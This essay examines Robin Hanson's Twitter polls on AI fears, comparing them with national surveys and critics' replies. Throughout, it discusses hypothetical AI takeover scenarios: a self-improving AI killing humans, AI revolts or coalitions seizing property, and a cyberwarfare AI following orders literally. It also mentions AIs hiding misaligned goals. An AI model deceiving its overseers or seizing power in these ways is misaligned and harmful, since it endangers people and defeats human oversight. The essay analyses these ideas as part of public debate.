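# Robin Hanson's Twitter polls on attitudes to AI risk

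## Robin Hanson and how his Twitter polls work

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, often polls his followers on Twitter (now X). In the spring of 2023, most of those who answered said their main fear about AI was "foom", in which a single system suddenly improves itself far beyond all rivals and takes control. Hanson thinks this is very unlikely. He argues that fear of AI is mostly discomfort with any distant, much-changed future, and he has used his followers' answers to support this view. How strongly they support it depends partly on how Twitter polls work and on what Hanson does with the votes.

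### Hanson on foom and alignment

Hanson has an unusual background for an economist. His George Mason University biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists a doctorate in social science, master's degrees in physics and philosophy, and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. Since 1988 he has worked on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He also proposes "futarchy", a form of government based on such markets. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world run by software copies of human brains, and *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018, with Kevin Simler) is about hidden motives.

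In September 2019 Hanson told interviewers from AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that the foom argument was the main one his co-blogger Eliezer Yudkowsky had put to him more than a decade before. Yudkowsky, who in 2023 called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown of AI research, held that safety work had to start early because nobody could know when the jump would come or do much about it afterwards. Hanson agreed that this follows if the scenario is right. He never put its probability at zero, but he thought Yudkowsky and others overestimated it.

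His doubt depends on what he calls lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few big jumps rather than many small steps. If human-level AI is on average two centuries away and will arrive in one jump, each year carries a 1-in-200 chance, which is enough to justify preparing now. If it takes many small advances instead, the arrival date varies much less around the average and people get some warning. Hanson argued that the historical evidence supports small steps. For example, the most-cited academic papers collect only a small part of all citations, and the best locomotives since about 1800 improved fairly smoothly. In the same interview he put human-level AI at least a century away, an estimate that now looks wrong. His doubt about foom could still be right, because fast progress need not be lumpy. In his 2023 Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he wrote that "fast"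 did not mean "lumpy" in the industrial revolution or the computer age.

The essay that reports the poll finding also defines foom as a series of steps. An AI trying to improve itself finds a method far faster than any before it, which works on a very wide range of tasks and through many orders of magnitude of gain. The AI somehow changes from a tool into an agent with its own goals, and those goals change radically. Humans are then worth more to it as atoms than alive, so it kills them. Hanson gives the whole scenario much less than a one percent chance, because most of the steps seem rare to him and the owners of a valuable AI, who test and monitor it, would have to miss the change. A commenter on LessWrong's linkpost of *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* replied that one step is unnecessary, because an AI may have the wrong goals before it starts to grow. This seems correct, and dropping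 an assumption can only raise the scenario's probability, though how much depends on how unlikely the radical change of goals was.

An AI is aligned if it has the values its makers want it to have. Hanson also applies the term to people. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a blog post from about the same time as the essay, he calls human descendants unaligned if their values, beliefs and behaviour differ from ours, and he expects that they will. He reasons that human cultures are very malleable and have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy over the last 100,000 years. He expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so, which means values would keep changing with or without AI.

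Hanson describes an aligned AI in loaded terms, as one "fully totally enslaved" to human wishes, including wishes that people would find hard to put into words. Someone who only wants an AI not to kill anyone is asking for much less, and a vote against "unaligned" AI doesn't show which of the two the voter had in mind.

### What a Twitter poll records

Hanson types a question as an ordinary post and adds up to four answers. According to X's help page on polls, each answer can have up to 25 characters, or about four words, and the poll can stay open for five minutes to seven days, with one day as the default. Anyone who sees the post can vote once. Most of these people are presumably followers, but reposts show the question to others. Voters see the results as soon as they have voted.

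Twitter limits each poll option to 25 characters, which is too short to define "foom", so voters use their own definitions unless the question gives one. Another commenter on the LessWrong linkpost suspected that the popular answer of 2023 also included slower scenarios with no sudden jump.

Each poll produces a percentage for each answer and a total number of votes. For example, Hanson once asked at what level people should try to repair harmful cultural change. In *3 Levels of Culture Fixes* he reported 28% for reversing specific trends, 20% for adjusting the process by which cultures evolve, 31% for handing the problem to some competent institution, and 21% for none of these or for leaving the problem alone. He did not report the number of votes. Chance alone can easily move a share of 30% by three points in either direction with 1,000 votes, and by eight points with 120, so the lead of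 31% over 28% could be noise in both cases.

X does not reveal who voted or how each person voted, even to the person who posted the poll, so Hanson learns nothing about his respondents' age, country or politics. *Election Polls on Social Media* (2024), a study of presidential polls on Twitter, criticizes such polls for lacking systematic sampling and demographic information.

Hanson also cannot link one person's answers across two polls. To show that people fear AI because they fear the future, it would help to know whether the same individuals fear both, but two Twitter polls give only the share of voters who fear each. The correlations he reports are across items, not people. In *Status Marker Polls*, he compared 16 markers of social status and found a correlation of 0.87 between how proud people were of each marker in themselves and how much they thought it made a culture more adaptive.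 That correlation doesn't show whether any individual gave matching answers.

Even the vote total is a little uncertain. Grabowicz (2024) explained in *X Polls Skew Political Realities of US Presidential Elections* that X keeps a public vote count and a separate one that only the poll's author sees, and that the two can differ. When Grabowicz's team bought votes for its own polls about imaginary candidates, the gap between the counts closely matched the number of votes bought. That research concerned elections, though, and there is no obvious reason for anyone to buy votes in a Hanson poll.

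In *It's All Data*, an early post written after the 2018 book came out, Hanson said that he had about 24,700 followers and that a question typically drew roughly a thousand answers within a few hours. He conceded that his respondents don't represent any wider population, but argued that they don't need to. By April 2023 he had 77,000 followers, the most recent figure available. For *Who Cares About The Future?*, posted after Twitter had become X, he ran 24 polls and collected 2,932 responses, about 122 per poll. That is around 0.2% of 77,000 followers, compared with 4% for the early polls. Long series may tire respondents. A single question in the same post drew 531 votes, and Hanson noted "unusual low response rates" when he reported a run of 25 polls in *Seek What Outcomes Via Futarchy?*.

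### Medians from ranges

Many of Hanson's questions ask for a number, and four short answers can't cover every possible number, so he offers ranges and fits a lognormal curve to the share of votes each range gets. A lognormal curve is a bell curve over the logarithm of the answer, which suits questions where people disagree by factors of ten or a hundred. In *Lognormal Priorities* (2020), Hanson wrote that such curves typically fit his polls well. He suggested that if a person reaches an estimate by multiplying several rough guesses, the errors multiply too, and products of many noisy factors tend towards a lognormal shape.

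In an invented example, a poll asks how many years will pass before some event, with cut-offs at 10, 100 and 1,000 years. The four ranges, from shortest to longest, get 16%, 34%, 34% and 16% of the votes. Half the votes fall below 100 years, so the median is 100. In any bell curve, about 16% of cases lie more than one standard deviation below the middle, and 16% of voters chose less than 10 years. One standard deviation is therefore the factor of ten between 10 and 100 years, so the spread, or sigma, is the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.3.

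The average is another matter. For a lognormal curve,

average = median × exp(sigma² / 2)

which in this example comes to about 1,400 years, because a few enormous answers pull it up. It also matters that four shares adding to 100% contain only three independent numbers. The median and sigma use up two of them, which leaves one to check whether the curve fits at all. A single poll is a weak test of the lognormal shape.

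Hanson's 2020 post has a real set of results. He had asked how many people should be working full-time on each of these problems:

| Problem | Median | Average | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic words accidentally summon demons | 0.007 | 100,000 | 5.7 |
| A neglected god takes offence | 0.04 | 3,000,000 | 6.0 |
| Surprise alien invasion | 16 | 700 | 2.7 |
| Physics experiment destroys Earth | 22 | 4,000 | 3.2 |
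| Digging uncovers an ancient disease | 67 | 20,000 | 3.4 |
| Sudden arrival of very advanced AI | 680 | 400,000 | 3.6 |

AI has the highest median by a factor of ten, but its average is lower than the angry god's. Hanson advised preferring high medians over high averages, which makes sense given figures like these. The median for demons, 0.007 of one worker, is presumably the curve's extrapolation below the lowest range on offer. Respondents disagreed hugely even about AI, where a sigma of 3.6 means that the middle two-thirds of answers run from about 19 workers to about 25,000. When Hanson added seven more mundane problems to the list, getting more fresh air into air-conditioning systems scored 840, ahead of AI.

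The wording of a question can also change the median a lot. In *Who Cares About The Future?* Hanson asked how much weight people put, in all their choices, on things that will happen after they die. The median was 3.3%. When he asked only about what will happen to their own children, grandchildren, nieces and nephews after they die, the median rose to 9.4%, even though this is only part of what the first question covered. Hanson thinks this is because mentioning children brings them to mind, and he trusts the answer about the broader category more. A question that names one vivid AI catastrophe might inflate the weight people give it in the same way.

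### Priorities from comparisons

Some of Hanson's lists run to 16 or 32 items, and no Twitter poll holds more than four. For these he posts many polls, each offering a few items from the list, and estimates a "priority" for every item on a scale where the highest gets 100. He has given the rule in replies to readers: the percentage who pick each answer is proportional to that answer's priority. In a poll that offers items A, B, C and D, with priorities a, b, c and d, this means

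share of A = a / (a + b + c + d)

If four items had priorities of 100, 50, 30 and 20, which add up to 200, the rule would predict shares of 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%. The fitting works backwards, finding the set of priorities that comes closest to reproducing the shares in all the polls. The scores of two items that never appeared in the same poll can still be compared if other polls connect them.

The rule assumes that A beats B by two to one whatever the other options in the poll are. This may not hold for real voters. If a poll includes a near-copy of A, the copy will take votes mostly from A.

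In October 2024 Hanson ran polls on cultural drift, his name for the way a culture's values can change in harmful directions when too little selection removes the bad ones. He listed 16 scenarios for the future, among them paying parents to have children, letting capitalism control everything, and leaving AIs free to compete, and asked which were most likely and which most desirable. *Drift Poll Winner* reports that the 529 responses on likelihood fitted the rule well. The 943 on desirability fitted it badly despite their greater number, with twelve times the squared error even when 18% of the answers were treated as random. Hanson trusted little in the desirability ranking beyond the top few places. "Rational culture", which would choose its values by studying which past values had helped cultures survive, came first. "Generalized return" came second, but he called the two rather similar,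 and the rule handles such near-copies poorly.

Hanson does not treat the rankings as settling which scenario is best. A futarchy devoted to a sacred long-term goal had the lowest combined score, but in *Prioritizing Concrete Proposals* he called it the best option he could see.

For *Cultural Scenario Probabilities*, he returned to the likelihood question using the other method. He ran 22 polls asking for numerical chances, each conditional on some earlier development, took the medians from lognormal fits, and used them to derive an overall chance for each scenario. Respondents gave low chances to many of the specific possibilities, which left most of the probability on "something else". The results were also quite different from the earlier priority ranking, and Hanson wrote that this calls both into question. Priorities don't measure absolute chances, so the numbers could differ in size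 without a problem, but the scenarios should have come out in the same order.

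## What his followers said about AI, compared with national surveys

Hanson reported the spring 2023 poll in his Quillette essay of 14 April that year. After discussing several other worries about AI, he wrote that most respondents mainly feared foom instead. Only his summary of the result survives, without percentages, a vote count or the wording of the question, so "most" could mean 51% or 90%.

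### The fears that foom beat

Some of the worries Hanson had discussed were fairly ordinary. AI might make pollution or inequality worse, help the police and the military with surveillance and weapons, or produce more persuasive advertising and propaganda. Endless technical and social change might take civilization somewhere people don't want. AI might also take most jobs quite suddenly. Almost everyone who doesn't own AIs, or the hardware, energy, patents and land that AIs need, would then lose most of their wealth, and many could starve without charity or insurance.

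His other worries were about AIs gaining power. AIs might revolt only to free themselves from slavery, or a coalition of AIs and their allies might also grab other people's property, which Hanson accepted could leave most humans dead. AIs might get richer than humans without violence, because they are more patient or productive, until humans no longer run civilization. Hanson said this could happen surprisingly quickly if an AI economy grew much faster than ours.

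That makes at least six fears besides foom, but a Twitter poll allows only four answers. Hanson must have grouped the fears, left some out or spread them over several polls, and the alternatives to foom would have been different in each case. If a voter's worst fear is that AIs kill nearly everyone, and only one answer is about this, they will pick it whether they expect the killing to follow a sudden jump or decades of gradual progress.

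This is why it matters whether the popular answer also covered slower scenarios, as the LessWrong commenter claimed. The commenter may have seen the poll itself, which would give the objection more weight. Even if not, the objection is plausible, because someone can fear an AI takeover without believing in every step of foom.

Some catastrophic fears don't involve a takeover. Another reader of the essay described a scenario in which a government in a crisis releases an AI built for cyberwarfare, well short of superintelligence, with badly thought-out orders. The AI follows them literally and paralyses the enemy's power plants, airports and dams within hours, killing millions. The enemy then releases its own AI. This reader thought such scenarios much more likely than foom over the next decade or so. Someone with this fear might well have voted for whichever answer sounded most catastrophic.

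If the objection is right, the poll doesn't measure fear of foom. It would still show that Hanson's followers feared an AI catastrophe more than job losses or propaganda, provided he offered those as answers.

The result also doesn't measure how afraid the voters were, since a person who thinks AI is a minor problem can still have a main fear about it. In Hanson's 2020 polls, AI ranked behind fresh air in air-conditioned buildings. ChatGPT may have raised its ranking since then, but a question about people's main AI fear doesn't measure that.

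### AIs, human descendants and taking sides

Hanson thinks our human descendants will be unaligned too, so he wanted to know why people worry so much more about AIs. That same April, in an addition to a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he wrote that most respondents did seem far more worried about unaligned AI than about unaligned humans. He said they presumed that such humans must still share far more of our values, and complained that they couldn't explain much about why.

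He gave no numbers here either, and it isn't clear that "respondents" means people who voted in a poll, since Twitter polls don't collect explanations. Hanson probably got the reasons, or the lack of them, from replies and comments. People who reply to an economist's posts about AI are likely to have stronger views than people who only vote.

Hanson has better figures on a related matter he calls partiality, a tendency to favour one's own side. For *Types of Partiality*, an Overcoming Bias post probably from the same spring, he ran nine Twitter polls. Each poll covered one divide, such as tall against short, and asked respondents which side they were on and whether they tried to favour it. This gave four possible answers, the most a Twitter poll allows. Hanson then calculated what share of each side said they favoured their own.

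About 80% favoured their own side on the divide he labels "humans", compared with about 57% for politics, 29% for gender and 23% for height. On some other divides, only one side was notably partial. For example, 43–47% of the young, the poor and introverts favoured their own side. Hanson's explanation is that people see these groups as the weaker side and allow them to "punch up".

The "humans" divide was presumably between humans and AIs. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, posted on Overcoming Bias in May 2023, Hanson wrote that people are more inclined to favour a side between humans and AIs than on almost any other divide. The 80% fits with his report that followers worry more about unaligned AIs than about unaligned descendants. But people can favour one side without fearing the other, as most parents favour their own children without fearing anyone else's.

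The 80% is also odd because Hanson lists "humans" among the divides where both sides are about equally partial, which implies that some voters put themselves on the non-human side. A commenter wondered who they were and suggested reptilians from inside the hollow earth. Presumably some voters were joking, and there is no way to tell how many answers to the other polls were jokes.

Hanson's followers also voted on a future in which AIs are free to compete, in his October 2024 polls on cultural drift. They did not rank it in the top two for desirability, but the ranking was too unreliable to show much about their views on AI.

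These answers don't show which policies respondents support. Someone who fears foom could still oppose a pause in AI research, perhaps because they expect it to fail, and someone who fears only job losses could support one.

### National surveys in the same weeks

Pollsters were asking Americans about a pause at the time because the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, had published a petition for a six-month moratorium. In his May post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson quotes a YouGov survey of 20,810 American adults, in which 69% supported a six-month pause in "some kinds of AI development" and 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Younger people seemed more concerned than older ones, while region, gender and party made no meaningful difference.

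So extinction by AI already worried close to half the country, or at least close to half the country said so when YouGov brought it up. The research group Rethink Priorities tried to find out what such answers mean. In April 2023 it recruited 2,523 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept the 2,444 who completed the survey and passed its attention checks. It then adjusted the answers statistically to match the make-up of the US adult population. This makes it a representative survey in a way that no Twitter poll is. Its estimates included these:

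| View | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| A federal agency should regulate AI, as the FDA regulates drugs | 70% |
| Support a pause on some AI research | 51% |
| AI will do more good than harm | 48% |
| AI will do more harm than good | 31% |
| Worry about AI a fair amount or more in daily life | 28% |
| Extinction from AI within 50 years is at least moderately likely | 22% |
| Extinction from AI within 10 years is at least moderately likely | 9% |
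| AI is the most likely cause of human extinction | 4% |

The share of Americans who take extinction by AI seriously is 46%, 22%, 9% or 4%, depending on the question. The 4% figure comes from the only question where people had to choose between AI and other dangers. Nuclear war led with 42%, and climate change, asteroids and pandemics also ranked above AI. Hanson's followers had to choose too, but only between fears about AI, so an American who named nuclear war could easily have voted for foom in his poll.

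Rethink Priorities pointed out that people answering YouGov's question about concern might be saying how probable they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Any question about a "main fear" is ambiguous in the same way. Hanson's May post quotes forecasts from a study by Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock, who asked for the chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 humans alive by 2100. The median AI expert said 3.9%, and the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record in prediction, said 0.38%. A voter could accept the lower figure and still name this outcome as their main fear, because it would be so much worse than losing a job.

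The April 2023 questions can't show directly which AI fear was most common among the public, because neither organization reported results from a question that asked people to choose from a list of AI harms. The closest evidence is Rethink Priorities' finding that expecting more harm than good from AI correlated with daily worry more strongly than expecting extinction did. Its researchers suggested that job loss and similar harms are easier to imagine, and that people may dwell on them because they feel able to do something about them. That seems reasonable, but "more harm than good" could also include extinction, so the correlation doesn't show that people feared job loss more than foom.

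Support for a pause was more consistent. Rethink Priorities cites YouGov results of 58–61% in favour across three wordings, and its own survey found 51% with a question that also mentioned technology leaders who disagreed with the petition. Opposition was between 19% and 25% on all four questions. Answers about regulation varied more. When Monmouth University asked in January 2023 about an agency like the FDA, 55% were in favour, compared with 70% when Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question three months later.

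The most striking disagreement was over whether AI will do more good than harm. Only 9% of Monmouth's respondents expected more good, compared with 48% in the later survey. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which probably made people imagine something more hostile. The description may not explain the whole 39-point gap, because Monmouth also offered fewer answers and had a smaller sample. But if a short description can contribute to a gap this large, the missing wording of Hanson's poll matters a lot.

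A commenter on Hanson's partiality polls noted that respondents skewed 94% male. Rethink Priorities found that men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause, although more men supported a pause than opposed it. Hanson's followers might therefore be less supportive of a pause than the public, even if more of them fear foom.

### Superintelligence against nearer harms

Travis M.'s *Study Report*, published by the website Clearer Thinking, describes an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans. They rated 16 possible concerns about AI from 0, "not at all concerned", to 4, "extremely concerned". The six highest-rated concerns were, in order, misinformation, scams and manipulation, authoritarian control, job losses, concentration of power, and autonomous weapons.

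Superintelligence came 13th, below plagiarism and students secretly using AI for their essays, and just above low-quality AI content. Respondents saw it defined as an AI that drastically surpasses humans in every domain and gains the power to shape civilization, potentially in harmful ways. This definition is close to foom but leaves out the sudden jump.

Superintelligence's exact rank means little. The top three concerns scored clearly higher than the bottom twelve, but many neighbouring items were too close to separate with any confidence. Superintelligence still scored above 2, or "somewhat concerned", on average, but people were more worried about things that AI is already doing, such as producing deepfakes and cloning voices for scams.

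The contrast with Hanson's poll is large, but part of it could come from the method. In a rating survey, people can say they are extremely concerned about everything, and to some extent they did. The 16 ratings were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48 between any two. A person who gives both deepfakes and superintelligence a 4 would still have to choose between them in a Twitter poll, and might choose superintelligence because it could kill everyone. The ratings can't show how often this would happen.

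The 403 respondents were also a convenience sample. Clearer Thinking recruited them through its own platform, Positly, and Travis M. describes no weighting to match the population. Their advantage over Hanson's voters is that they didn't come to the survey by following someone who has argued about foom for years. The two and a half years between the surveys could matter too, since deepfakes and AI scams became much more familiar in that time.

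Answers in Twitter polls are short, and one part of the study examined whether more detail changes how worried people say they are. About half the respondents saw only a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the rest also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence mentioned a billion AIs working together and the possible end of all life on earth. Across all 16 concerns, the longer descriptions raised the average rating by just 0.14 points, which could easily be chance. So a lack of detail may not change how worried people say they are, though it can still change what they think they are voting for.

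The Clearer Thinking list had a separate item for people gradually handing more and more control to AIs, which would not require superintelligence, and it ranked seventh. If Hanson's winning answer covered both sudden and gradual takeovers, people who worry about either could have voted for it.

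## Hanson's argument that fear of AI is fear of the future

Hanson thinks people who say they fear unaligned AI are mostly reacting to the prospect of unaligned descendants, which he expects with or without AI. His April 2023 post starts from three premises about cultural change. The premise about how fast culture will change in the future needs the most defending.

### Unaligned descendants without AI

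The first premise is that human cultures are very malleable. Hanson considers this the main lesson of anthropology, and history has plenty of examples. In the spring of 2023 he recorded a series of conversations about AI risk, and the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased three of them at length in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. In one, Hanson lists things about our world that would bother ancient people: we no longer worship their gods or respect their family lineages, we talk back to authority, and we care more about romance than about devotion to family.

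Hanson's next premise is that cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. For example, he thinks farming pushed people towards obedience and hierarchy, and that growing wealth has let them drift partway back to foragers' values. The premise seems broadly right, but nobody has a unit for measuring values, so it is hard to check whether they have changed at roughly the same pace.

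The last premise is that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson says a doubling took about 1,000 years a few centuries ago and about 250,000 years in 18,000 BC. Fifty times today's rate would mean a doubling every three or four months. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to another of Hanson's posts, quotes his forecast that the economy may double every few months or faster after a transition lasting roughly a decade.

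It's hard to see what could speed up the economy this much except AI. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, told Hanson that he could hardly imagine technology advancing without heading towards AI. In Hanson's own *The Age of Em*, rapid growth comes from software copies of human brains, which many people would count as AI. Without AI or brain copies, values would probably still drift, but too slowly for anyone alive now to meet descendants with alien values. Our descendants might well be unaligned, but they would be much less frightening to compare AI to.

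Hanson grants three differences between his default future and foom. In foom, the descendants come from "metal and math" instead of sex and parenting, the change happens much faster, and a single AI takes over instead of a whole world of changing agents. He doubts that the material can matter much and finds the speed implausible. He gives more weight to the single AI, because a whole world of agents is more likely to respect the property of obsolete humans, who could then retire and live off their investments. Hanson admits that this is far from assured if one decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at today's pace.

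### Uneasy audiences and nuclear power

The polls support only a small part of the argument, namely that foom was the AI fear Hanson's followers found most worrying. He bases his conclusion that this is a fear of the future on his own observation that foom resembles the future he expects by default, and on about four decades of talking to futurists and their audiences.

In Hanson's experience, most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes a distant one in plausible detail, and then they become deeply uncomfortable. They usually calm themselves by thinking of it as science fiction. He thinks ChatGPT and similar systems made this harder, because people could suddenly see a future in which AIs fill many important roles.

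Hanson's four decades of experience with audiences are some evidence, even without figures, but those audiences heard about particular futures. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson's example, software minds do almost all the work and ordinary humans live in retirement at the margins. Someone might dislike this world because it is distant and strange, or because people like them have lost control of it. To tell which, Hanson would need to describe an equally strange future in which ordinary humans do well, and see whether audiences are as uncomfortable.

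Hanson also draws two historical analogies. Fifty years ago, he says, the public saw a nuclear-powered future unusually vividly and in effect voted against it. People have reacted similarly to the genetic engineering of humans. He believes they would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming. If long-term change has been good on balance, he argues, that is partly because people didn't foresee it, and moments when they see the future clearly are dangerous.

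Aaronson agreed with Hanson that stopping nuclear power was a mistake, but recalled that some of the most thoughtful people of the 1970s considered it an existential risk. If so, they were afraid of a catastrophe rather than of change, though they may have been badly wrong about the danger. Nuclear power is therefore better evidence that people overestimate the dangers of new technology than for Hanson's argument that they fear the future. It is still a fair warning to anyone worried about AI.

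### Why AIs worry people more than descendants do

Respondents to Hanson's polls worried far more about unaligned AIs than about human descendants with equally changed values. If fear of AI were only fear of a changed future, the two should alarm people about equally. Hanson answered that respondents couldn't explain much about why AIs worried them more.

This reply is weak because people often can't explain judgements that turn out to be correct. A better reply, based on Hanson's own theory, is that people fear a future only once they can picture it. ChatGPT gave people a picture of AI, but few can clearly picture their descendants ten generations from now. A fair test would describe both to the same people in equal detail.

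Hanson also argued that anyone who thinks AIs are far less aligned than human descendants must think those descendants are far less likely than AIs to kill earlier generations, even if culture changes much faster than it does today. He asked his readers how sure they were of that. Most people could reasonably be fairly sure, since the young have rarely tried to wipe out the old, though culture has never changed as fast as he expects it to.

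By May, after more than a dozen conversations, Hanson had shifted his emphasis to how much people "other" AIs, which means treating them as alien and suspect because they seem different. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that this was the best single factor for explaining people's opinions. In his account, people who feel strongly partial towards humans also tend to think that some human core will limit how much our descendants change, and that goodwill keeps the peace among humans. They expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive and good at coordinating a violent revolution. Hanson takes the correlation among these views as evidence that partiality drives them, because he finds it puzzling otherwise.

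The correlation between these views isn't very puzzling. Someone who thinks training will give AIs strange goals has reason to expect deception, because such AIs would do well to hide their goals, and reason to want strict controls. People may also have picked up the whole set of views from the same few writers. The correlation itself is Hanson's impression of the people he talked to, since separate Twitter polls can't link one person's answers. He accepts that seeing differences can cause othering and that othering can cause people to see differences.

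Hanson's own views are just as closely correlated, so if correlated views are a sign of bias, both sides are biased. He feels little partiality towards humans, expects early AIs to share many of our values, and trusts law and competition more than goodwill. He also suggests that being on the autistic spectrum makes him more tolerant of unusual minds.

Hanson's newer explanation, othering, is also hard to reconcile with his older one, fear of the future. If people feared the future in general, they would be about as alarmed by greatly changed humans as by AIs. Othering predicts more alarm about AIs, which fits what Hanson's respondents said. But if people fear AIs because AIs seem especially alien, their fear is mostly about AI after all. Hanson could say that both explanations describe discomfort with difference, but this is vague enough to fit almost any answer people might give.

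In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) argues that Hanson needs to refute two claims made by people who worry about AI. They think AIs are more likely than future humans to kill everyone, and more likely to create a future with almost nothing of value. Hanson denies both claims and attributes the extra fear of AIs to arbitrary partiality. If he is wrong about either claim, there is a good reason for the extra fear. Carlsmith points out that a man who likes murder is also "different", and parents have good reason to keep their children away from him. He adds that Yudkowsky and others like him don't care that AIs run on silicon, and would generally be happy to care for the welfare of a sentient AI.

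Hanson has two reasons for his denial. He expects companies to design AIs to fit into human roles, which should make them think and act roughly as we do, and he expects laws and social incentives to restrain them as they restrain us. Carlsmith rightly finds this under-argued. An AI could do a human's job very well without sharing human values, and laws that protect humans may stop working once AIs hold most of the hard power.

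### Humans who only want paperclips

If people mainly object to metal minds, they should be fairly relaxed about biological humans with odd values. In February 2024 Matthew Barnett, who is more optimistic about AI than most people in the effective altruism movement, ran three Twitter polls relevant to this claim. He described them in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, his thread of short posts.

The polls asked whether people would accept immigration through a portal from another universe. One society consisted of humans very similar to us. In the other two, people looked and acted like humans, but in one they each cared only about their own family, and in the other they cared only about maximizing paperclips. Barnett stressed that everyone in all three societies was biological and had human-level intelligence. While voting was still open, he reported that his followers, mostly effective altruists,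 were much happier to admit the similar humans than either of the other groups. He gave no percentages.

The people in all three societies have human bodies, so the difference in the answers presumably comes from their values. This supports Hanson's original argument, because it suggests that changed human descendants would alarm people if someone described them clearly enough. Nobody expects descendants who care only about paperclips, but clannish societies have existed, and Barnett's followers were reluctant to admit the family-only society, which is an extreme version of one.

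The same result counts against the idea that people fear AIs just because they are artificial. Barnett still read it as partiality towards humanity, and saw no other defensible reason for the choice. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with him in the thread. Greenblatt would be almost as happy with aliens who had something like altruism and moral reasoning but differed from us in nearly every other way as with humans very similar to us. He would be quite unhappy with humans whose genes made them care only about paperclips. Preferring those aliens to those humans is hard to explain as partiality towards humanity. Barnett answered that he also counts as partiality an irrational belief that humans, or evolved beings generally, are unusually ethical. But he was assuming that the belief is irrational, which was the point in dispute.

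None of the polls included a society of AIs with human values. If Barnett's followers had welcomed such AIs as readily as the similar humans, he could have ruled out that his followers disliked artificial minds. Immigrants from another universe also aren't the respondents' descendants, and people might judge their own great-grandchildren more kindly.

### Catastrophe, law and human nature

Many people who fear AI are enthusiastic about other technology, which would be odd if their fear of AI were a fear of the future. One of them, who wrote *Problems with Robin Hanson's Quillette Article On AI*, a LessWrong critique of a later Hanson essay, wants better technology, an end to death, and beings far more intelligent than any living human. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks AI will very likely destroy everything of value, told Hanson that he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilization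 that had the values of China in 2000 BC.

Hanson's answer, in Lantz's paraphrase, is that most people would oppose all change if they understood how strange the future will probably get. This doesn't explain the fears of people who have thought about strange futures for years and like many of them. That objection works well if Hanson is trying to explain Yudkowsky or Mowshowitz, but less well if he is explaining the general public. Hanson only said "mostly", and such people are far fewer than the 46% of Americans who told YouGov they were concerned about extinction by AI.

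Lantz raised another problem at the end of his account, suggesting that people who fear AI are really worried about catastrophes, which he called "rocks in front of our canoe, not distant shores". A reader of Hanson's original post had similarly noticed that Hanson's list of differences between foom and the default future doesn't clearly mention the death of all humans, which seems a large omission.

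Hanson has replied that when he presses people on foom, a sudden jump in AI ability, a great many give up the idea and say the real problem is that AIs will be different. He also thinks human descendants might seize property and even lives from older generations. But someone who gives up on foom can still expect AIs to kill everyone a few decades later. Aaronson told Hanson that Yudkowsky's camp worries about something trivial replacing us, such as an AI that fills the universe with tiny molecular squiggles. Hanson calls the similar idea of an AI turning everything into paperclips a cartoonish extreme, because he can't imagine evolution favouring it. Yet he admitted to Mowshowitz that a future of vast uniformity would be pretty disappointing. He too would regret some futures but thinks them unlikely, so his dispute with Yudkowsky is about how probable they are and has little to do with fear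 of change.

Hanson and Aaronson came closest to a clear disagreement when discussing law. Hanson thinks people worry too much about whether AIs will share our values. He said that if you were moving to a foreign country, you would ask whether it had a stable legal system and respected property. Aaronson replied that a Jewish person considering a move to Europe in the 1930s would have needed to look at the culture as well as the laws. He doubted that any law could protect people from a sufficiently powerful group with fundamentally alien values. This is Carlsmith's worry about hard power, and Hanson's example of corporations doesn't remove it, because humans have so far enforced the laws that restrain large companies.

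Some of Hanson's critics think human nature limits how far our descendants can drift. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, suggested to him that people have core values, such as experiencing happiness, which change much less than their other values. Hanson replied that ancient people cared little about happiness compared with us. He also asked how abstract a core value is supposed to be, and he sees no principle for deciding. Someone might accept the loss of a song if hip hop survives, the loss of hip hop if music survives, or even the loss of music if people enjoy something similarly complex and skilful.

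Mowshowitz thought that most ancient people, after shock and reflection, would endorse most of our values, including our rejection of slavery. Hanson doubts this because he thinks arguments rarely change values. But he also says that laughter, love and law exist for functional reasons, so some version of each will probably last. He uses this argument to reassure people about AIs, but it should apply to human descendants as well, which makes them sound less unaligned than they do in his original post.

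Carlsmith raises a more awkward possibility for Hanson, that human values really will drift until our descendants create a world we would find worthless even after careful reflection. If so, people who care about the future have a reason to exert more control over human descendants, not a reason to relax about AIs. Carlsmith is uneasy about such control, and Hanson is more so. Hanson told Mowshowitz that managing our evolution would take some form of global government, which has enormous perils, and he told Grace that a civilization afraid of change might stay in the solar system forever and slowly decay. These dangers are serious, and they are a better argument against strict control of AI than any theory about why people fear it.

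### Whether AIs count as descendants

Hanson also argues that we shouldn't fear AIs even if we instinctively do. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, August 2023), he wrote that evolution gave us a fear of strange and powerful rivals who live alongside us, but favours creatures that support their descendants, including very different ones. He defines your "genes" as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour. By this definition, most human genes have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. He counts AIs as our literal descendants because we are now giving them tendencies towards things like laughter, friendship and democracy.

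Hanson compares fear of AI to a plan to keep everyone on Earth in case people living in space one day outnumber those on Earth. Nobody lives in space permanently yet, and anyone who does will descend from people on Earth, so there is no rival side to resist. He thinks AIs will expand into a larger space of possible minds in the same way.

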